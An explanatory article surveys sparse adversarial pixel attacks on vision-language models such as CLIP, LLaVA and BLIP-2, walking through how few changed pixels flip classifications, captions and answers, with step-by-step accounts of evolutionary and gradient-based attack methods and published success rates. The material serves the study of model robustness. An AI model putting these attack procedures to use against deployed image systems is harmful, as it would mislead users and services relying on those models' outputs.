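# Sparse pixel perturbations against vision-language models: how few changed pixels disrupt classification, captioning and question answering

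## How one image encoder serves classification, captioning and question answering

A sparse perturbation changes between a handful and about one per cent of an image's pixels and causes a model to interpret the image incorrectly. Vision-language models relate images to text. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, scores how well a text matches an image. LLaVA, BLIP-2 and OpenFlamingo generate text about an image, such as a caption or the answer to a question. All of these models use an image encoder to turn pixels into vectors, and the text generators use CLIP's encoder or a closely related one. One altered image can therefore disrupt several tasks through the encoder.

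Hu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *XSPA*, changed 1,532 pixels of a 384-by-384 image, about 1.04 per cent, along two crossing lines. They ran the altered images through four CLIP-style encoders and six text generators, and reported worse performance in classification, captioning and question answering. The expected effect of such a small change depends on how pixels become features and which features each model uses.

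### From pixels to patch tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which applies the transformer, a network built for sequences of words, to sequences of image squares. Cutting an image of H by W pixels into squares of P by P pixels gives N = HW/P² squares. For example, a 384 by 384 image cut into 16 by 16 squares gives 24 rows of 24, or 576 squares.

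Each square holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The encoder lists these values as a vector and multiplies it by a learned matrix to produce the square's patch token. It then adds a learned vector for the square's position. The sequence also includes a class token, which belongs to no square and starts out identical for every image. This brings the number of tokens entering the first layer to 577. Model names usually give the size of the network and the side length of the squares. ViT-B/16 is the base version, with 12 layers and 16-pixel squares, and ViT-L/14 is the large version, with 24 layers and 14-pixel squares.

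Each layer mixes the tokens by self-attention. For each token, the layer computes a weight for every token in the sequence, with the weights summing to one, and adds the weighted average of the tokens' transformed versions to the original token. A small network then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the state of the class token, called the pooled vector, serves as the summary of the whole image.

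Changing one pixel initially affects only the patch token for the square that contains it. Because the first step is multiplication by a matrix, raising one colour value by δ adds δ times one row of that matrix to that token and leaves the other 576 tokens unchanged. One layer later, the change can reach all of them. In older convolutional networks, each layer combines only neighbouring positions, so a local change spreads outwards layer by layer. Global attention lets a few pixels in one corner directly affect the summary of the image, but it does not by itself make a transformer fragile, since a layer may give the altered square very little weight.

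### CLIP: one image vector against several label vectors

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, without a fixed list of categories. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each followed by a learned linear map into a shared space. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusted the model to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of all the mismatched pairings in the batch.

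The user supplies the list of labels after training, which is why the method is called zero-shot classification. To sort a photograph into dog, cat or bus, one writes a short text for each label ("A photo of a dog."), encodes the texts, and compares each text vector with the image vector. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is the sum of the coordinate-by-coordinate products of the two vectors after both are scaled to length 1. CLIP then multiplies each cosine c by a learned factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With the factor at its cap, the probability of label k is exp(100c_k) divided by the sum of exp(100c_j) over all labels j. The model predicts the label with the highest cosine. The best CLIP model reached 76.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of a thousand categories, without using any of its 1.28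 million labelled training images.

Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of coordinates, but four are enough to show the mechanism. Let the text vectors for dog, cat and bus be (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), and let the image vector be (0.28, 0.26, 0.15, 0.91). The cosines are then the image vector's first three coordinates. Cosines this low are realistic even for a good match: *OpenFlamingo* (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023) trained its models partly on a collection of image-text pairs with CLIP cosines of 0.28 or more. Suppose a perturbation shifts the image vector to (0.26, 0.28, 0.15, 0.91).

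| Label | Cosine, clean | Probability, clean | Cosine, shifted | Probability, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.28 | 88% | 0.26 | 12% |
| Cat | 0.26 | 12% | 0.28 | 88% |
| Bus | 0.15 | under 0.001% | 0.15 | under 0.001% |

Rotating the image vector by about 1.6 degrees has changed a fairly confident "dog" into an equally confident "cat". The predictions are this confident because the factor of 100 turns a gap of 0.02 between cosines into odds of more than seven to one.

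Only the component of the shift along t_cat − t_dog affects the swap. If v is the image vector and Δ the shift, the label changes from dog to cat once Δ · (t_cat − t_dog) exceeds the original gap v · (t_dog − t_cat), which here is 0.02. A much larger shift along the fourth coordinate, where none of the three labels has any weight, would not change the order. An attacker can therefore change the label with a small shift in the right direction, without destroying the image's representation. The label list also matters, because adding labels can only bring the nearest rival closer. Hu and colleagues used the 80 object categories of COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes.

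### What the text generators take from the encoder

A language model writes one token at a time, a token here being a word or a piece of a word. The probability of a whole answer is a product over its tokens:

p(answer | image, question) = ∏ p(xᵢ | image, question, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

The probability of each word depends on the image features and the words already written. If altered features change an early word from "dog" to "cat", the later words continue from "cat".

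Captioning and question answering use the same image features and differ mainly in the accompanying text. For captions, Gao and colleagues follow the image with "Output:" and stop generation after 20 tokens. For questions, they supply the question and "Short answer:" and stop after five tokens. The designs differ in which image features they use and how they pass them to the language model.

In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) chose the simplest connection for LLaVA. A learned projection matrix maps each grid feature from CLIP's ViT-L/14, one vector per image square, into the space where the language model represents words. The language model then processes these vectors like extra words in its prompt, which requires no change to its architecture (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a two-layer network and, according to *Comparison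 Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024), uses the CLIP version for 336-pixel images. With 14-pixel squares, this again gives 24 × 24 = 576 patch tokens. Training adjusts the projection first, then the projection and the language model together (*Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, 2025). The image encoder keeps its original CLIP weights throughout.

Liu and colleagues also compared features from before and after the encoder's last layer. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, accuracy was 90.92 per cent with the earlier features and 89.96 per cent with the last-layer features. They suggest that the last layer's features mainly represent global, abstract properties, while the earlier features keep more local detail. This is a plausible guess, because the difference is under one point and comes from a single benchmark.

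*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) connects the image encoder to the language model through the Q-Former, a small transformer with 32 learned query vectors that gather information from the encoder's features by attention. For a 224-pixel image, ViT-L/14 produces 256 patch tokens and a class token, each a vector of 1,024 numbers. The Q-Former takes these 257 vectors from the second-last layer, which worked slightly better than the last, and condenses them into 32 vectors of 768 numbers, less than a tenth of the volume. These pass through a linear map and then precede the text in the language model's input. During pre-training the Q-Former learns to extract the information most useful for producing text, so a disturbance in the patch tokens may or may not reach the language model.

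OpenFlamingo, an open reproduction of DeepMind's Flamingo, also uses a bridging module but feeds its output into the language model at a different place. It sends patch features from CLIP's ViT-L/14 through a "Perceiver resampler", which in the original design also uses learned queries to turn any number of image features into 64 visual tokens (*Flamingo*, 2022). Instead of joining the prompt, these tokens go to extra attention layers inside the language model, so the model can draw on them repeatedly as it generates text. The smallest version of OpenFlamingo has an extra attention layer after every language model layer, and the largest has one after every fourth.

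CLIP's classifier uses only the pooled vector, LLaVA uses patch tokens, and BLIP-2 and OpenFlamingo use the output of a bridging module that works from patch-level features. None of the three generators uses the final vector that CLIP compares with its labels. Because the same layers produce both that vector and the patch tokens, we might expect the tasks to fail together, but they may not.

Hu and colleagues describe four of the six generators in *XSPA* as based on EVA-CLIP, a later and larger relative of CLIP. The count reaches four only if it includes OpenFlamingo and the ViT-L version of BLIP-2. But Gao and colleagues report that every OpenFlamingo model uses CLIP ViT-L/14 as its encoder, and Li and colleagues report the same for that version of BLIP-2. Any comparison of results by encoder family has to allow for this error.

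### Access, transfer and success

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to an input x, small by some chosen measure, that causes a model to give a wrong output for x + δ. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the limit on δ as ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. Setting p to infinity limits how much any single value can change but allows every value to change. Sparse attacks start with p set to zero, which limits only the number of changed values, and often add a limit on the size of each change.

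An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can calculate the gradient, which is how fast the model's error changes as each colour value changes. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. The two main options are then to search by trial and error with many queries, or to compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a model whose weights the attacker does have, and hope it also works on the target. A perturbation that works on a model other than the surrogate is said to transfer. Of the 65 attack and vulnerability studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 assume black-box access, 16 assume white-box access, and the rest are in between or mixed.

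CLIP is a natural surrogate because its weights are public and LLaVA, BLIP-2 and OpenFlamingo were all built around an encoder kept frozen during pre-training. Hu and colleagues had white-box access to a CLIP-style surrogate and did not adapt the perturbation to the text generators. In their controlled comparisons, the surrogate was OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an open reproduction of CLIP. The three generator designs described above use encoders with different weights and 14-pixel squares instead of 16-pixel ones. The perturbation therefore had to transfer to a different network, grid and set of features to spoil a caption.

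Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, so it looks for the δ that maximises the model's loss against the true answer. A targeted attack has to produce a specific wrong output chosen in advance, so it minimises the loss against that output. In the toy example, an untargeted attack has to overcome the gap of 0.02 between dog and cat, while an attack targeting "bus" has to overcome a gap of 0.13. When the target differs from the true label, every targeted success in classification is also an untargeted success, so the targeted success rate cannot exceed the untargeted rate.

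The distinction needs more care when the model generates text. These models make many mistakes on clean images. Without task-specific training, the best BLIP-2 version answers 65.0 per cent of questions correctly on VQAv2, a standard question-answering benchmark, and the largest OpenFlamingo answers 52.7 per cent. A wrong answer to an altered image is therefore evidence of an attack only if the model answered correctly on the clean image. A targeted answer is usually stronger evidence, since a confused model will seldom produce the chosen phrase by accident. The exception is a question with only two possible answers, where any wrong answer is the targeted one. A caption can also get worse in many ways, from a lost detail to a wrong animal, without naming the attacker's chosen object.

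The number of pixels an attack must change depends on the task and the kind of failure intended. A number large enough to swap one CLIP label for its nearest rival may be far too small to put a chosen word into a caption, or to make the label, the caption and the answer all wrong for the same image.

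## The pixel budget: what counts as few changed pixels

The pixel budget is the largest number of pixels that an attack may change. It does not limit how much each pixel changes, so an attack that changes very few pixels can still alter the image a great deal. Comparing two sparse attacks requires the number of pixels changed, the size of the changes and the resolution of the image.

### Three measures of the same change

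An image of H by W pixels has 3HW colour values, here on a scale from 0 to 1, and a perturbation δ adds a number to each. Three measures describe its size:

- L0 is the number of pixels in which at least one colour value changes.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single colour value. A limit on it is a magnitude bound.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. It measures total distortion, and its square is often called the energy.

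*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) counts a pixel once whether one of its colours changes or all three do. *σ-zero* (2024) instead defines L0 as the number of non-zero components, which for a colour image means colour values. By that definition, a perturbation of 1,532 pixels has an L0 between 1,532 and 4,596.

Two perturbations with the same L2 can have very different L0 and L-infinity values. In a 32-by-32 image, changing one pixel by 0.5 in all three colours gives an L0 of 1, an L-infinity of 0.5 and an L2 of √(3 × 0.5²), or 0.87. Changing every pixel by 4/255 in all three colours also gives an L2 of 0.87, but the L0 is 1,024 and the L-infinity is only 0.016.

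### Why a percentage needs a resolution

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changed single pixels in images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories. One pixel is about 0.098 per cent of such an image, but about 0.002 per cent of a 224-by-224 image, a common input size for vision transformers.

*Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (Botocan, Meier and Dolamic, 2024) makes the same comparison but mistakenly gives 10.24 per cent for the 32-by-32 image, citing Su and colleagues, who give 0.098 per cent. The correct shares differ by a factor of 49, the ratio of the two image areas. The misprinted figure would raise that factor to about 5,000, exaggerating the difference about a hundredfold.

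Hu and colleagues give two figures for the share of the image covered by the X in XSPA, and resolution alone can account for nearly all of the difference. In their main text, the X covers about 1.76 per cent of a 224-by-224 image, or roughly 880 pixels. In their appendix, it covers 1.04 per cent of a 384-by-384 image, or 1,532 pixels. The share falls even though the count rises because a line of constant width gains pixels in proportion to the side of the image, while the area grows with the square of the side. The same X should therefore fall from 1.76 to about 1.03 per cent when the side grows from 224 to 384.

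The effect of changing one pixel also depends on whether the attacker changes it before or after preprocessing. Before an image reaches the encoder, software resizes it to the encoder's input size and often crops it. If resizing enlarges a 32-by-32 image to 224 by 224 by copying pixels, one altered pixel becomes a block of 49. If it halves the width and height of a large photograph by averaging each two-by-two block, the resulting pixel keeps only a quarter of the change. If it instead keeps one pixel in four and discards the rest, it will usually remove the change altogether.

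Botocan and colleagues changed the image after preprocessing, so that differences in how the models resize images could not affect the comparison. They acknowledge that an attacker who changes the original file needs less knowledge, because they do not have to know how the model resizes it. They also argue that their set-up is realistic, since companies offer models through interfaces that accept images of a fixed size. That argument holds only if the service does not resize the altered image again.

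They describe Su and colleagues as having changed the original images, which is accurate for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet. For ImageNet, Su and colleagues first resized each photograph to 227 by 227 pixels and then searched for a pixel to change in the resized version. They note that preparing the images differently, such as by cropping, could change the success rate.

The 1,532 pixels in XSPA are likewise counted on the 384-by-384 image. LLaVA-1.5 and the ViT-L version of BLIP-2 take smaller images, and resizing changes the number of altered pixels and partly blends their values with those of neighboring pixels.

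### A small area with the energy of a dense attack

For XSPA, Hu and colleagues report a mean peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 34.17 decibels. PSNR is a logarithmic measure of the average squared change. The calculation below uses it only to recover the energy of the perturbation, not to judge how visible it is. The calculation is based on their published averages, and they do not state its result themselves.

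1. The image has 384 × 384 = 147,456 pixels, of which the X covers 1,532, or 1.04 per cent.
2. The magnitude bound is 0.25, or 63.75 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Image files store whole steps, and rounding gives 64/255 = 0.25098, which is exactly the largest change that Hu and colleagues measured.
3. On a scale from 0 to 1, PSNR = −10 log₁₀(MSE), where MSE is the mean squared change over all colour values. A PSNR of 34.17 therefore gives an MSE of 10^(−3.417), or 0.000383.
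4. The square root of 0.000383 is 0.0196, or 5.0/255. This is the root-mean-square change over the whole image, including the 99 per cent of pixels that did not change.
5. The image has 3 × 147,456 = 442,368 colour values, so the L2 is 0.0196 × √442,368, or about 13.

A dense perturbation that changed every colour value in the image by 5/255 would have the same L2. Researchers commonly bound dense attacks at 4/255 or 8/255, which would give an L2 of about 10 or 21 at this resolution if every value changed by the full amount. XSPA's L2 falls between these two, so it is comparable to that of a dense attack even though XSPA changes few pixels.

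The perturbation's energy is concentrated in the X. Dividing the MSE by the share of changed pixels and taking the square root gives a root-mean-square change of about 49/255 inside the X, three quarters of the maximum. Hu and colleagues report a mean absolute change of 0.0018 over the whole image, which corresponds to about 44/255 inside the X. The two figures are consistent, since they are close and a mean absolute change cannot exceed the root-mean-square change. The calculation is approximate only because averaging decibels across images gives a typical energy instead of the exact mean.

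Choosing different pixels hardly changes this. Hu and colleagues also tested saliency Top-k, which selects the pixels where the attack's loss has the largest gradient on the clean image. With the same number of pixels and the same bound, the result was 34.60 decibels, or about 4.7/255 over the whole image.

Even a single pixel can carry this much energy if the image is small. When Su and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 networks, the chosen pixel changed by an average of 123 to 145 steps out of 255 per colour, depending on the network. Over the image's 1,024 pixels, a change of 123 steps is a root-mean-square change of 123/√1,024, or about 3.8 steps, so the total distortion is close to that of a dense attack at 4/255.

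### Why finding the best pixels is hard

Once an attacker has fixed the support, which is the set of positions that may change, they can use the gradient to optimise the colours in the ordinary way. Choosing the support is harder because each pixel is either in it or out of it. A 32-by-32 image has 1,024 possible supports of one pixel and about 9.3 trillion of five. For 1,532 pixels out of 147,456, the number of possible supports has about 3,700 digits.

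*SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) notes that minimising the number of changed pixels is NP-hard, so no known efficient method is guaranteed to find the minimum in every case. Practical attacks instead look for a small set of pixels that may not be the smallest possible.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual method for dense attacks, also works poorly here. It repeatedly takes a step that raises the model's error and then moves to the nearest perturbation within the budget. With a magnitude bound, the second part is easy because each colour value can be cut back to the limit independently. The set of allowed perturbations is also convex, meaning that the halfway point between any two of them is allowed too. This isn't true of a pixel budget, because if the budget is one pixel, the halfway point between changes to two different pixels alters both and exceeds the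 budget.

To return to a budget of k pixels, PGD keeps the k largest changes and resets the others to zero. A pixel that would become useful only after several steps can be reset every time, before its change grows large enough to keep. According to Zhong and Liu, the attack is therefore very likely to get stuck on a set of pixels that small steps cannot improve, even though better sets exist.

Fixing the support in advance, as Hu and colleagues do with the X, avoids the problem. The attack then searches only over 4,596 colour values, each with its own limits, but it may miss the most sensitive pixels.

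Attacks that do choose their pixels define the task in one of two ways. In some, such as Su and colleagues' attack, the attacker fixes the number of pixels and measures how often the attack succeeds, so the pixel count is a limit set in advance. Others, such as *SparseFool*, continue until the label changes and try to change as few pixels as possible, so the count is the number the method used.

### Evolutionary search

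Su and colleagues used differential evolution, a search method that improves a population of trial solutions. It is a black-box method and needs only the model's class probabilities. For a one-pixel attack it works as follows:

1. Create 400 random candidates, each consisting of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values.
2. For each candidate, build a challenger by taking one randomly chosen candidate and adding half the difference between two others.
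3. Apply each challenger to the image and query the model. In a targeted attack a better challenger raises the probability of the target label, and in an untargeted one it lowers that of the true label.
4. Keep the better of each candidate and its challenger.
5. Repeat for up to 100 rounds, stopping early once the probability passes a set threshold.

Each candidate includes the pixel's position as well as its colour, so the search adjusts both together. Each extra pixel in the budget adds five numbers to the candidate.

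Changing one pixel changed the label of 22.6, 35.2 or 31.4 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images that the networks had classified correctly, depending on the network. These figures are a better guide to how often one pixel can change a correct prediction than the 68.36 per cent in Su and colleagues' abstract. That figure comes from a Kaggle version of the test set that contains blurred, rotated and noisy images, and it includes images that the networks had misclassified. Even random search succeeded on 49.7 per cent of the Kaggle images for one of the networks, compared with 68.7 per cent for differential evolution.

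On the Kaggle images, changing three pixels instead of one raised the untargeted success rate against one network from 68.7 to 86.5 per cent and the targeted rate from 19.8 to 40.6 per cent. On ImageNet, Su and colleagues attacked AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and changing one pixel changed the label in 16.04 per cent of cases on a sample of 150 images. They used no more queries than for CIFAR-10, although the images have 50 times as many pixels, so a longer search might have succeeded more often.

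None of these attacks had a magnitude bound, and the average changes of 123 to 158 steps per colour are large. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) describes a variant that controls distortion during the search and changed five pixels by an average of 19.39 steps per colour. If every altered value moved by that average, the root-mean-square change over a 32-by-32 image would be about 1.4/255, well under half that of the one-pixel attack. Changing five pixels slightly can therefore distort an image less than changing one pixel a lot.

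The main drawback of evolutionary search is the number of queries it needs. Su and colleagues needed between 12,400 and 25,600 model evaluations per image on average. Botocan and colleagues used the same approach against CLIP and three other multimodal models, with budgets of 4, 9 and 16 pixels and up to 30,000 queries per image.

### Treating the decision boundary as flat

*SparseFool* uses gradients to reduce the number of queries. It makes two approximations. It replaces the pixel count with the sum of the absolute changes, a convex measure that tends to favour a few large changes over many small ones. It also treats the boundary between two labels as flat near the image, which turns the search into a problem with a simple solution:

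1. Run DeepFool, a fast dense attack, to find a nearby image with a different label.
2. At that point, calculate how strongly each colour value affects the difference between the new label's score and the original label's score. These weights define the flat boundary.
3. Take the colour value with the largest weight and change it as far as necessary to reach the boundary. If it hits its limit first, leave it there and continue with the next largest weight.
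4. Check the label. If it has not changed, because the real boundary is curved, start again from the altered image.

Suppose the gap to close is 1.0, and the three largest weights are 2.0, 1.5 and 0.4. If each colour value may change by at most 0.3, changing the first by 0.3 closes 0.6 of the gap and changing the second by 0.27 closes the remaining 0.4, so two colour values are enough. With a limit of 0.1, changing all three closes only 0.39, and the attack has to change many more. Lowering the magnitude bound therefore raises the pixel budget the attack needs.

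Modas and colleagues found that an attack must apply the limits on colour values while it chooses which changes to make, not afterwards. An earlier version of their method ignored the limits and changed the label of almost every image by altering 0.037 per cent of the pixels, but many of the new colour values lay outside the valid range. Clipping them to that range reduced the success rate to 13 per cent.

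With valid images, *SparseFool* changed the label every time on four ImageNet classifiers, and the median share of changed pixels was between 0.14 and 0.29 per cent. Randomly changing the same number of colour values succeeded in only 9.6 to 18.2 per cent of cases, so success depends far more on the choice of pixels and colours than on simply changing that many values. The pixel count again depends on image size as well as the share. If each network received images of its usual size, the 0.14 per cent for Inception-v3 (299 by 299) is about 125 pixels, while the 0.18 per cent for VGG-16 (224 by 224) is about 90.

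On CIFAR-10, *SparseFool* changed a median of 1.07 per cent of the pixels on one network and 1.27 per cent on another, or about 11 and 13 pixels. The one-pixel method, with its budget raised until it succeeded, changed only about two pixels, but it took between 100 and 170 seconds per image, while *SparseFool* took less than one. The true minimum can thus be several times smaller than the count from a fast method.

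Modas and colleagues also varied the limit on how much each pixel value could change, using 100 ImageNet images. Raising the limit beyond about 25 steps out of 255, or 0.1 of the full range, hardly reduced the number of pixels the attack had to change. A sparse attack on those classifiers therefore did not need extreme colours, at least when it could choose which pixels to change.

### Learning the mask and smoothing the count

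*SparseFool* has no fixed budget, and Zhong and Liu report that its success drops drastically if one cuts its perturbations down to a set number of pixels. Their own method, Sparse-PGD, takes the number of pixels k as an input and never exceeds it. It writes the perturbation as δ = p ⊙ m. The array p holds a proposed colour change for every pixel, the mask m is 1 for the k chosen pixels and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies them position by position. The mask comes from a third array, which gives every pixel a continuous score. Each iteration has four steps:

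1. Calculate the gradient of the model's loss for the image with the current perturbation.
2. Move the proposed colour changes one step in the direction that raises the loss, and clip them so that the image stays valid.
3. Adjust the scores in the direction that raises the loss, then set the mask to 1 for the k highest scores.
4. Stop if the label has changed. If the mask has stayed the same for three iterations in a row, replace the scores with random ones.

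The scores let a pixel move gradually towards selection, which ordinary PGD does not allow. Selecting the k highest-scoring pixels is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so Zhong and Liu leave it out when they calculate how to adjust the scores. One version of their attack updates the proposed colours only for the chosen pixels, which refines the current selection. The other updates them for every pixel, so that a newly chosen pixel already has a useful colour. Both versions can change a pixel to any valid colour.

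*σ-zero* goes back to minimising the count, and makes the count itself smooth. It replaces L0 with the sum

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

over all components, where σ is a small positive number. An unchanged component contributes 0, and a component with a large change contributes almost 1. With σ = 0.001, for example, a change of 0.25 counts as 0.98 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. Unlike the true count, this sum has a gradient, which shows the optimiser which small changes it can shrink to zero. The attack alternates between two goals. While the label is still correct, it works on changing the label, and once the label is wrong, it works on reducing the count. The number of changed components is thus an outcome of the attack, and one has to convert it from colour values to pixels before comparing it with the other budgets.

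### Published budgets side by side

The number of pixels that counts as "few" varies widely. XSPA changes about 96 times as many pixels as the largest budget of Botocan and colleagues, but only about 33 times as large a share of the image. In the table, "none" means that colours may take any valid value. The *SparseFool* counts are calculated from the median shares, assuming each network's usual input size. The 2017 and 2018 results concern classifiers trained on fixed categories, so they show what sparse attacks could do to earlier models but cannot replace tests on CLIP.

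| Attack | Pixels changed | Share of image | Resolution | Magnitude bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1, 3 or 5 | 0.098% to 0.49% | 32 × 32 | None |
| Su and colleagues, ImageNet | 1 | 0.0019% | 227 × 227 | None |
| Modas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | About 11 to 13 | 1.07% to 1.27% | 32 × 32 | None |
| Modas and colleagues, ImageNet | About 90 to 146 | 0.14% to 0.29% | 224 × 224 or 299 × 299 | None in the main test |
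| Botocan and colleagues, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 4, 9 or 16 | 0.008% to 0.032% | 224 × 224 | None |
| Hu and colleagues, XSPA appendix | 1,532 | 1.04% | 384 × 384 | 0.25 (64/255 after rounding) |

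## Where the changed pixels lie: scattered pixels, solid blocks and fixed shapes

A pixel budget limits how many pixels an attack changes, but not where they lie. The attacker may be allowed to place each pixel separately, required to keep them together in a solid shape that can move around the image, or restricted to positions fixed before seeing the image. Each rule is stricter than the one before. Botocan and colleagues compared separate pixels with solid shapes, using up to 16 pixels against CLIP and other models of its generation. Hu and colleagues compared fixed shapes with each other and with freely chosen pixels, using 1,532 pixels against a CLIP-style encoder.

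### Sixteen pixels in six arrangements

Botocan and colleagues attacked four multimodal models that classify an image by comparing it with text labels. CLIP ViT-B/32, AltCLIP and GroupViT use vision transformers to encode images. ALIGN uses EfficientNet, a convolutional network that slides small filters called kernels across the image. For comparison, they also attacked ResNet-50 and VAN-base, two convolutional classifiers trained directly on ImageNet's thousand categories.

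Each model was tested on 100 random ImageNet images that it classified correctly. The attacks changed 4, 9 or 16 pixels to any colour, either scattered or in one of five solid shapes: a row, a column, a diagonal in either direction, or a square block.

The search used differential evolution, as in the one-pixel attack, but with 300 candidates and up to 100 rounds. It made each new candidate by adding 0.55 times the difference between two other random candidates to the best one so far, then mixing in some values from the old candidates. It kept the best 300 of the 600 old and new candidates. An attack succeeded if its score was positive. In a targeted attack, the score was the probability of the target label minus the highest probability of any other label. In an untargeted attack, it was the highest probability of any wrong label minus the probability of the original label.

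A candidate with 16 scattered pixels has 80 numbers, five for each pixel. A candidate with a solid shape of 16 pixels has 50, because it needs only one starting position instead of a position for each pixel.

The table gives the best targeted result for each model with 16 pixels. Botocan and colleagues measured clean accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet images.

| Model | Image encoder | Clean accuracy | Best arrangement | Targeted success |
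|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | Convolutional | 54.4% | Block | 74% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Vision transformer | 56.0% | Scattered | 68% |
| GroupViT | Vision transformer | 31.9% | Scattered | Over 55% |
| AltCLIP | Vision transformer | 69.9% | Block, by a little | Almost 50% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 80.9% | Scattered | At most 45% |
| VAN-base | Convolutional | 80.2% | Scattered | At most 25% |

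On CLIP, four scattered pixels produced the target label for 50 per cent of the images, and 16 did so for 68 per cent. Blocks of the same sizes did so for 33 and 50 per cent. On GroupViT, the success rate for scattered pixels was above 55 per cent at every pixel budget, while the rate for blocks never exceeded 47 per cent.

Untargeted attacks succeeded more often than targeted ones, by about 25 percentage points on ALIGN, 15 on AltCLIP, 10 on CLIP and GroupViT, and 5 on the two ImageNet classifiers. On ALIGN, a 4-by-4 block changed the label of 99 per cent of the images, although it covers only 0.019 per cent of the model's 289-by-289-pixel input.

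Botocan and colleagues also ran a random version of each attack, which drew 300 new candidates in every round instead of improving the old ones. With 16 pixels, random blocks changed ALIGN's label for 85 per cent of the images. The attack had up to 30,000 attempts per image and needed only one to work, so the chance of a single random block changing the label could be much lower. If all images were equally easy to attack, a chance of about one in 16,000 per attempt would produce the 85 per cent success rate.

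On some models, the evolutionary search achieved little compared with the random versions. On GroupViT, random scattered pixels did about two points better than optimised rows. On ResNet-50 and VAN, random search came within about five points of the optimised rows, columns and diagonals.

Where blocks did more damage than scattered pixels on ALIGN, the scattered search had failed to find arrangements at least as good. A scattered attack may put its pixels anywhere, including side by side, so every block is also a permitted scattered arrangement, and a perfect search over scattered arrangements could never do worse than a search over blocks. The failure is unsurprising because a 4-by-4 block has only 81,796 possible positions in ALIGN's input, while the number of ways to choose 16 separate pixels has 66 digits. The result shows that effective blocks are common enough on ALIGN to find quickly,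 but not that a block is the most damaging way to use 16 pixels.

### Patch tokens and kernels as explanations

Botocan and colleagues suggest that scattered pixels work best against the vision transformers because they fall into different squares of the image and so disturb many patch tokens, while a solid shape disturbs only a few. Self-attention then combines information from many damaged tokens.

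To show how large this difference is, the table below gives the average number of squares that 16 randomly placed pixels touch in a 224-by-224 image. It uses the square sizes of CLIP ViT-B/32 and of ViT-L/14, the encoder in AltCLIP.

| Arrangement of 16 pixels | CLIP ViT-B/32 (49 squares) | AltCLIP, ViT-L/14 (256 squares) |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 13.8 | 15.5 |
| Diagonal | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Row or column | 1.4 | 2.1 |
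| Block | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Scattered pixels reach many more tokens, which fits their lead on CLIP and GroupViT. But the number of tokens reached doesn't explain the ranking among solid shapes. If it did, diagonals would beat rows and rows would beat blocks. On CLIP with 16 pixels, the order was reversed. Blocks did best, followed by rows, then columns about two points behind.

Botocan and colleagues attribute the block's success to a different mechanism, which is that it changes more of the information within a single square. Both mechanisms may be real. But an explanation based on spreading in one case and concentration in the other could fit almost any ranking, so the ranking alone is weak evidence for it.

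AltCLIP is the clearest exception. Scattered pixels did better than the block with budgets of 4 and 9 pixels, with success rates of 35 and 46 per cent, but at 16 pixels their success rate levelled off and the block did slightly better. AltCLIP's squares are smaller than CLIP's, so almost every scattered pixel lands in its own square, and scattering should have helped at least as much as it did on CLIP. Botocan and colleagues suggest that the result may be connected to the greater depth and width of AltCLIP's encoder, but they did not test this.

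Another possible reason is the size of the squares. A 4-by-4 block fills 8 per cent of one of AltCLIP's 14-pixel squares but only 1.6 per cent of one of CLIP's 32-pixel squares, so it can alter an AltCLIP token more thoroughly. Sixteen scattered pixels reach about 28 per cent of CLIP's tokens but only 6 per cent of AltCLIP's. This is also speculation, and a small difference measured on 100 images could be due to chance.

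ResNet-50 and VAN pose a more serious difficulty, because neither divides the image into patch tokens, yet scattered pixels were still the best arrangement on both, though by smaller margins. The simplest explanation that covers all of these models is that an attack can place each scattered pixel wherever the model is most sensitive, whereas in a 16-pixel block the position of the first pixel fixes the other 15.

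The experiment cannot separate the effects of this freedom and the number of tokens reached, because scattering the pixels increases both. A pattern of 16 widely spaced pixels that moved as a unit would separate them, because it would reach about as many tokens as scattered pixels but give the attacker only one position to choose, as a block does.

Experiments with larger blocks hold the shape constant while varying the number of tokens disturbed. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) placed 16-by-16-pixel blocks on images for DeiT-S, a vision transformer classifier that turns each 16-by-16-pixel square of an image into a token. Some blocks covered exactly one square, and others sat on a corner where four squares meet and covered a quarter of each. For the normally trained DeiT-S, blocks covering one square produced much higher loss than those spread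 over four. Both kinds reduced accuracy to zero, so the difference was in how wrong the model became. Still, if disturbing more tokens always helped the attack, the blocks spread over four squares would have produced the higher loss.

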